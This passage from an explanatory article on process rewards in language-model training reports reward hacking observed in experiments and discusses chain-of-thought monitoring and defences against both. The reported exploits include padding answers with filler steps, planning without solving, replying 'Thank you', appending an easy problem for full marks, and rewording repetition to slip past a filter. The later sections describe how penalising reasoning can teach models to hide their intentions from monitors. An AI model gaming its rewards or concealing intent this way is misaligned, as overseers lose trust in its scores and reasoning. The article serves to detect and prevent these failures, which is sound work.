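Dr.Credit instead credits a specific earlier step. When the agent visits a page and finds new support, the method also credits the search that returned the page's address, because the page's value may have been unclear until the agent read it. This raised the average on four benchmarks from 59.7 to 60.4, and scoring the short extracts from unvisited pages raised it to 61.7. When Zhu and colleagues added a rule that passed later credit back to earlier turns at a discount, the average fell to 59.9. This suggests that crediting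 the actual source works better than giving every earlier step a share, although the comparison may rest on a single run of each version. A shop could use the same idea by searching its log for the step that first selected the wrong order number.

*Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the first mistake in mathematics and programming solutions and treats everything after it as faulty. A teacher model first solves the problem. If its solution passes an automatic check, the teacher uses it to find the first mistake in each failed attempt. The method initially gives tokens before the mistake an advantage of 0 and those after it the usual negative advantage, then subtracts the average over all tokens in the group.

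If two of four 100-token attempts are right and the other two go wrong after 60 tokens, GRPO would give every token in the right attempts +1 and every token in the wrong ones −1. Setting the 60 sound tokens in each wrong attempt to 0 makes the average over all tokens 0.3. Subtracting that average gives the right attempts +0.7, the faulty endings −1.3 and the sound beginnings −0.3, a much smaller penalty than the original −1. Han and colleagues also tried giving the sound beginnings a positive advantage before the subtraction. At the highest setting, solutions became about 30 percent longer and accuracy fell, possibly because the model was rewarded for extending the easy part.

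The experiments tested whether locating the mistake helps beyond simply having a teacher. In the control condition, the same teacher gave one verdict on each whole attempt. Locating the first mistake added an average of 1.4 points over this control across 12 combinations of student, teacher and subject, with results ranging from no gain to 3.4 points. Both students were small models, with about 4 billion parameters each.

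Given a correct solution, the strongest teacher placed the mistake an average of 1.2 sentences from where human annotators did, while the two weaker teachers were off by 3.3 and 3.8 sentences. An error of three sentences matters little in a long derivation, but in a refund conversation it could put the blame on the wrong tool call.

Han and colleagues assume that everything after the first mistake is faulty, which suits a proof better than customer service. If the model refunds the wrong order, notices, tells the customer and reverses the payment, the penalty would discourage the recovery that the shop wants, so the developer has to score the recovery separately. The method also doesn't penalize successful attempts, including lucky guesses.

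## How models exploit process rewards

Precise credit doesn't help if the model can increase its reward without improving the behavior the reward was meant to encourage. Researchers call this reward hacking. Process rewards create many opportunities for it, because the score at each step can diverge from what the developer wanted.

### A shortcut for each norm

Each of the three invented cases has an obvious shortcut:

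| What the reward counts | Shortcut | Counter-test |
|---|---|---|
| A search followed by a citation | The model settles on an answer and cites a page that agrees | Replace the page with one that contradicts the answer |
| Opening the order before the refund | The model opens the order and ignores what it contains | Make the order conflict with the customer's description |
| A warning in the answer | The model adds the same warning to every answer | Ask a reader which question the warning belongs to |

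The page replacement is the test that separated models A and B in the section on evidence.

The refund shortcut works if the reward counts only the call that opens the order. The two-state machine described earlier would catch the shortcut, because the machine moves to "validated" only when the details match. Without such a rule, the fault can go unnoticed for a long time. If the details conflict in 2 percent of real refunds, a model that ignores every result still pays the other 98 percent correctly.

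The developer therefore has to plant conflicts, for example by changing "headphones" to "kettle" in the order record, and count how often the model pays anyway. If the model stops in all of 60 such cases, the developer can be 95 percent confident that it would pay in fewer than 5 percent of them in general. With 20 cases, the limit is 14 percent. Planted conflicts also help in training. If a fifth of the tasks contain one, and paying counts as a failure, ignoring the check lowers the average outcome reward by up to 0.2.

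A penalty for needless warnings stops the model from warning everyone, as the earlier payoff table showed, but the model can still attach one stock sentence to every high-risk answer. To catch this, the developer can show a reader a warning and four high-risk questions, and ask which question's answer included it. The reader can easily match "Many cold medicines contain the same ingredient" to its question, but "Please consult a professional" fits all four, so the reader will be right about 25 percent of the time. The test measures only whether the warning is specific, so someone still has to check that it is true.

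### Why adding up step scores rewards extra steps

Suppose the three steps of an attempt score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, and the 0.2 marks a faulty step. The model then learns to add four filler steps, such as restating the question, which score 0.9 each:

| How the developer combines the scores | Three steps | With four filler steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Lowest score | 0.2 | 0.2 |

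The faulty step is still there, but the sum has almost tripled and the average has improved. Only the lowest score is unchanged.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared training on the sum of the step scores with training on the lowest one. They trained a process reward model on human step labels collected by Lightman and colleagues, then used its scores to train mathematics models on about 8,000 problems. With summed scores, training of a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at the 25th update. By update 80, its average on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 percent before training to about 30 percent. With the lowest score, training remained stable for more than 200 updates.

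Developers often use process reward models to choose among finished solutions, ranking each solution by its lowest-scoring step because one bad step can ruin a derivation. The PURE method borrows this idea for reinforcement learning, which normally credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. If three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, their credits are normally 1.9, 1.0 and 0.8. PURE instead gives the lowest score to every step up to and including the worst one, and nothing to later steps, so the credits are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.

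In practice, PURE approximates this by reweighting the scores before adding them up:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}} \; r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of step $i$, and a small value of $T$ puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. With $T = 0.1$, the paper's setting, the reweighted scores in the example add up to 0.202 before the filler and 0.205 after it, so the four filler steps add 0.003 instead of 3.6.

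For a norm of conduct, scoring an attempt by its lowest-scoring step prevents the model from making up for a violation with good steps elsewhere. If an unchecked refund scores 0, the whole attempt scores 0. But a second unchecked refund doesn't lower the score further, so after one violation, following the rule for the rest of the conversation no longer improves the score. The developer can avoid this by scoring each refund separately, using the lowest score among that refund's steps.

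### Plans without solutions, one giant step and "Thank you"

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which their models exploited the process reward. In one, where the reward was the sum of the step scores, a model learned to plan without solving the problem. When asked to compute the sum of three trigonometric terms, it wrote seven steps about which identities might help but never put in a number. The reward model scored planning steps higher than solution steps, some of which contained errors. Summing the scores widened that gap, so training encouraged planning and discouraged attempts to solve the problem. A refund model with the same flaw would explain why it should open the order without ever opening it.

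Another model learned to write its whole solution as one step. The cause was how the researchers compared attempts, and this can happen even without summed scores. One version of the method subtracted a baseline, the average step score of the other attempts, at every step. If two attempts each have step scores totaling 0.2 and the baseline is 0.05, an attempt with ten steps gets 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, while an attempt with one step gets 0.15. The reward model treated each blank line as the start of a new step, so the policy stopped writing blank lines. Calculating the baseline per token removed the incentive.

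In the third failure, models replied "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or wrote nothing at all. This happened in every run that used only the process reward, even when an attempt's reward was its lowest step score. In one run, the share of right answers dropped sharply at update 270 while the process reward rose. Cheng and colleagues explain that the reward model scores each step using only the text so far, so it can give a harmless sentence a high score even if no solution follows. Using the lowest score doesn't prevent this, because leaving out a hard step can only raise that score. For example, the attempt in the table would score 0.8 without its faulty step.

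Cheng and colleagues addressed this by checking the final answer on a tenth of the training problems, about 800, and using only process rewards on the rest. With this method, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged 53.3 percent on the five benchmarks, compared with 48.3 percent for outcome reward on every problem. Most of that gain comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. They report an average of 49.3 for process reward alone, but the five scores they list average 48.3, the same as for outcome reward. Adding the checked answers to the process reward also improved two other models' scores, by 2 and 3 points.

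All these figures come from each run's best checkpoint, so a later collapse doesn't lower them. The process reward's clearest benefit was faster training. On one benchmark, models trained with it needed about 30 percent as many updates to reach the same accuracy as models trained with outcome reward alone.

### Splitting, merging and appending

In the *ScalePRM* experiments, Rahman and colleagues found that different reward formulas pushed the number of steps in opposite directions. One formula gave 40 percent of the weight to the share of steps that the scorer marked as correct:

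$$R = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

where $k$ of the $n$ steps are correct and $y$ is 1 if the scorer accepts the whole solution and 0 if it doesn't. The model learned to split simple operations into several steps. It solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps at update 80 and in 39 steps at update 270. In the later solution, it used separate steps to say that $17_b$ is a number in base $b$, that $97_b$ is another, and that it would need to convert them.

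Splitting adds very little to the reward. If each solution has one wrong step, the share of correct steps rises from 18/19 to 38/39, which adds about 0.011. But like the small bonus for checking an order, this gain can determine which attempts GRPO reinforces when the scorer gives them all the same overall verdict.

Under another formula, the model merged everything into one step. Each correct step in a solution with $K$ steps earned $1/K$, and the algorithm then normalized the scores of all steps from all attempts together. Suppose there are two correct attempts, one with a single step and one with four. The step scores are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3. After normalization, the single step gets +2 and each of the other four gets −0.5. The algorithm then adds to each step's score the scores of the steps after it, so the longer solution's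 first step gets −2, even though it contains no mistake.

Both problems arose in versions without a penalty on the number of steps. Rahman and colleagues don't specify how large such a penalty should be. In the splitting example, a penalty of about 0.0005 per step would cancel the gain, but it would also make merging more attractive. A developer could penalize only lengths outside the usual range. Steps that a norm requires should be exempt, or the model will avoid the penalty by not opening the order.

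The most damaging exploit appeared when Rahman and colleagues used only the scorer's overall verdict as the reward and didn't restrict the format of the response. One problem asked how many minutes a woman's walk takes. The model answered 2.5 instead of 204, then appended an easy matrix multiplication and solved it correctly. The scorer gave the response full marks. With the two scorers that also judged individual steps, the average training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates, while accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero. With a scorer that gave only a final verdict, this happened after about 400 updates.

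The fix was a format rule that a program can check. A response earned no reward unless it had exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with no text after the answer. The equivalent in the refund case would be to reward the check only if it covers the order number in the refund call, so that the model can't earn credit by validating an easier order.

With the format rule in place, rewarding only the overall verdict gave an average accuracy of 41.1 percent on three benchmarks. Another method, which did not reward wrong steps in accepted solutions or penalize right steps in rejected ones, reached 44.0 percent. This method also led to ever longer solutions when the number of steps was not penalized, because the scorer missed more of the mistakes in long solutions.

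### Defences and their costs

**Penalties for repetition** take little compute, but models can easily evade them. In another run, Cheng and colleagues combined checked answers with doubled process rewards. Training collapsed at update 365, after the model began to produce long, repetitive responses that still passed the answer check. The researchers tried using a program to find repeated strings of text and giving those responses a reward of 0. The model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the program couldn't detect. A broader penalty might catch this rewording but could also punish useful repetition, such as reading the order number back to the customer.

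**A held-out judge** measures the model's conduct but never contributes to its reward. If the training judge's average score rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while the held-out judge's rises only from 0.6 to 0.62, the model has probably learned to exploit the training judge. In *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used one model to score reasoning during training, another to compare the final answers, and a third to confirm the comparison. A held-out judge requires at least one more set of judgements and offers weak protection if it shares a bias with the training judge.

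Judges can also reach the right verdict for bad reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that critique two answers and then choose the better one, a task where a guess is often right. Even when the choice was right, the critique was flawed 26 percent of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 percent for a specialized 7-billion-parameter judge. All three date from 2025, so current judges may do better.

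Asking another model whether a critique was sound worked poorly. On 49 critiques the researchers had labelled themselves, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73 percent of the time and a cheaper model 27 percent. When the models were also given a human critique and compared its main points with those of the critique they were judging, Gemini's accuracy rose to 92 percent and the cheaper model's to 73 percent. A developer could therefore have people write reasons for a few hundred verdicts and use those reasons to test the judge.

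Wang and colleagues measured the overlap between the two critiques with a score that rises when the model covers more of the human's points and falls when it adds points the human didn't make. Counting only the share of human points covered tended to cause reward hacking, presumably because a model can cover more points by listing every fault it can think of. A developer who scores medical warnings faces the same choice between the two measures. Wang and colleagues also kept updating the reward model during training, because the critiques it had to score changed as the policy learned.

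**Hidden criteria** are requirements that the developer measures but doesn't reward. In the refund example, the rewarded criterion could be "opens the order before paying", and the hidden one "mentions it when the item doesn't match". If the model goes from meeting the first 50 percent of the time to 95 percent, but still meets the second only about 50 percent of the time, it is probably opening orders without using what it finds. One drawback is that the model doesn't learn from the hidden criterion. The criterion also loses its value if the developer repeatedly uses it to decide which version of the model to keep, since that selects for versions that happen to satisfy it.

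**Altered evidence** is harder to evade because the model has to respond correctly to the change. It requires many runs per question, and the model can learn the wrong thing from crude alterations. If every planted conflict involves a kettle, the model may learn to look for kettles rather than conflicts. Developers have to vary the conflicts and keep some kinds out of training.

**Human audits** work best on the highest-scoring trajectories. Suppose 1 percent of all trajectories contain an exploit, and all of these score in the top 5 percent. If an auditor reads 50 trajectories at random, the chance of finding at least one exploit is about 39 percent. If she reads 50 from the top 5 percent, where one in five contains an exploit, she is almost certain to find one. She can't use that sample to estimate how common the exploit is overall, so she also needs to read some random trajectories. At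 ten minutes each, 50 trajectories take more than eight hours.

Developers also need automatic alarms, because an audit may come too late. In the run with doubled process rewards, the model went from its first long, repetitive "correct" response to collapse in about five updates of 512 attempts each, or about 2,500 attempts. Until update 361, no response that passed the answer check had hit the length limit. A program monitoring for such responses could have paused training when the first one appeared, and the developer could have returned to an earlier saved version.

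### Whether to score private reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a chain of thought that the user often doesn't see. A developer could have a judge score this text as well, but penalizing bad thoughts can teach a model to hide them without changing its behaviour.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why unscored reasoning is useful. The reasoning may contain information that training discourages a model from showing in its output, such as an intention to misbehave. An automated monitor can read it and block a suspicious action or pass it to a person. Suppose a refund model writes, "The details don't match, but I get credit for opening the order, so I'll pay." That sentence lets the monitor find the exploit, but if a judge penalizes it, the model can recover the lost reward either by refusing the refund or by leaving the sentence out.

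OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out early guidelines for reinforcement learning. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument about a system's risks. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. They also call for graders that penalize models for exploiting the training environment. A grader can follow both guidelines by basing the penalty on the model's actions.

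OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives the same reason for caring about this text, that a model is easier to monitor when it states its intention to cheat than when it omits it. OpenAI now measures how well monitors can detect such problems during training and before deployment.

Keeping the reasoning from every grader takes some care. OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning in some of the training of its recent models, and presented evidence that this had not damaged monitoring. Redwood Research, an outside safety research group, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. So some exposure doesn't necessarily make the reasoning useless as evidence, but accidental exposure differs from a reward designed to reshape the reasoning. An earlier study, OpenAI's *Evaluating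 chain of thought monitorability*, found that reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time didn't noticeably make models harder to monitor.

The argument for scoring a model's reasoning is that doing so can improve its answers. Liu, Guo and colleagues score the reasoning directly, using a checklist for each training question. A language model compares a better answer with a worse one and uses the difference to list things worth considering, such as the user's constraints. A judge scores the reasoning on each item from 2 to 10. The method subtracts 6 from the average score, divides by 4, and replaces any negative result with 0.

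Good reasoning and good answers tend to go together, so the method also subtracts the part of the checklist score that the answer's score already predicts. Suppose the checklist average is 9, which becomes 0.75. If the answer scores 0.6 and checklist rewards have recently been about half as large as answer scores, the method subtracts half of 0.6, or 0.3. The remaining 0.45, multiplied by a weight of 0.05, adds 0.0225 to the reward.

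Liu and colleagues compared training with this reward to the same training without it, across five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models trained with the reward had a win rate 7.7 to 10.9 percentage points higher than their loss rate. In the one model where they tracked length, the reasoning became longer while the final answers stayed about the same length. The longer reasoning may reflect more careful thought, or the model may be mentioning more items that could be on a checklist. The experiments measured answer quality and didn't test whether a monitor could still detect misconduct from the reasoning.

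Several methods in earlier sections also score reasoning, including FaithMed's medical criteria and the reward for arguing from evidence to explanation. Their gains support the practice, at least for small models on tasks where hidden intentions matter little. The objection is strongest for capable agents with access to payments or other people's systems, where missing one plan during monitoring could do much more harm than losing a few points of accuracy.

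A developer can avoid most of this conflict by scoring only visible behaviour, meaning the answer, its citations and the tool calls. The grader can still check the refund norm almost as well, because the order check and the payment are both in the log. The same is true of the norm about limitations, since the parent can act only on a warning that appears in the answer. For the two medicines, the tool log and the answer are still enough to check retrieval, support and order. The grader can no longer see whether the model privately reached its conclusion before it searched, but the written reasoning was never reliable proof of that, so the developer needs the page replacement test in either case.

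If an auditor wants to see the steps of an argument, the model can write a short visible summary of its evidence before the conclusion. The developer can score the summary like any other part of the answer. A reader can check each statement against the sources, though the summary may not describe how the model reached its conclusion.

Hiding the reasoning from the judge doesn't fully protect it from training. A penalty on the whole attempt also applies to the reasoning tokens. Penalizing only the refund call removes this direct pressure, but the reasoning may still change because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the call.

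The developer can also bring this pressure back by how she uses the monitor. If she deletes every training attempt it flags, the model learns only from attempts whose reasoning looked innocent, which rewards hiding bad intentions almost as directly as a judge would. She can instead use a flag to find the flaw in the task or the reward. In the refund example, she would change the reward to require matching details on every attempt, whatever the model wrote in its reasoning.
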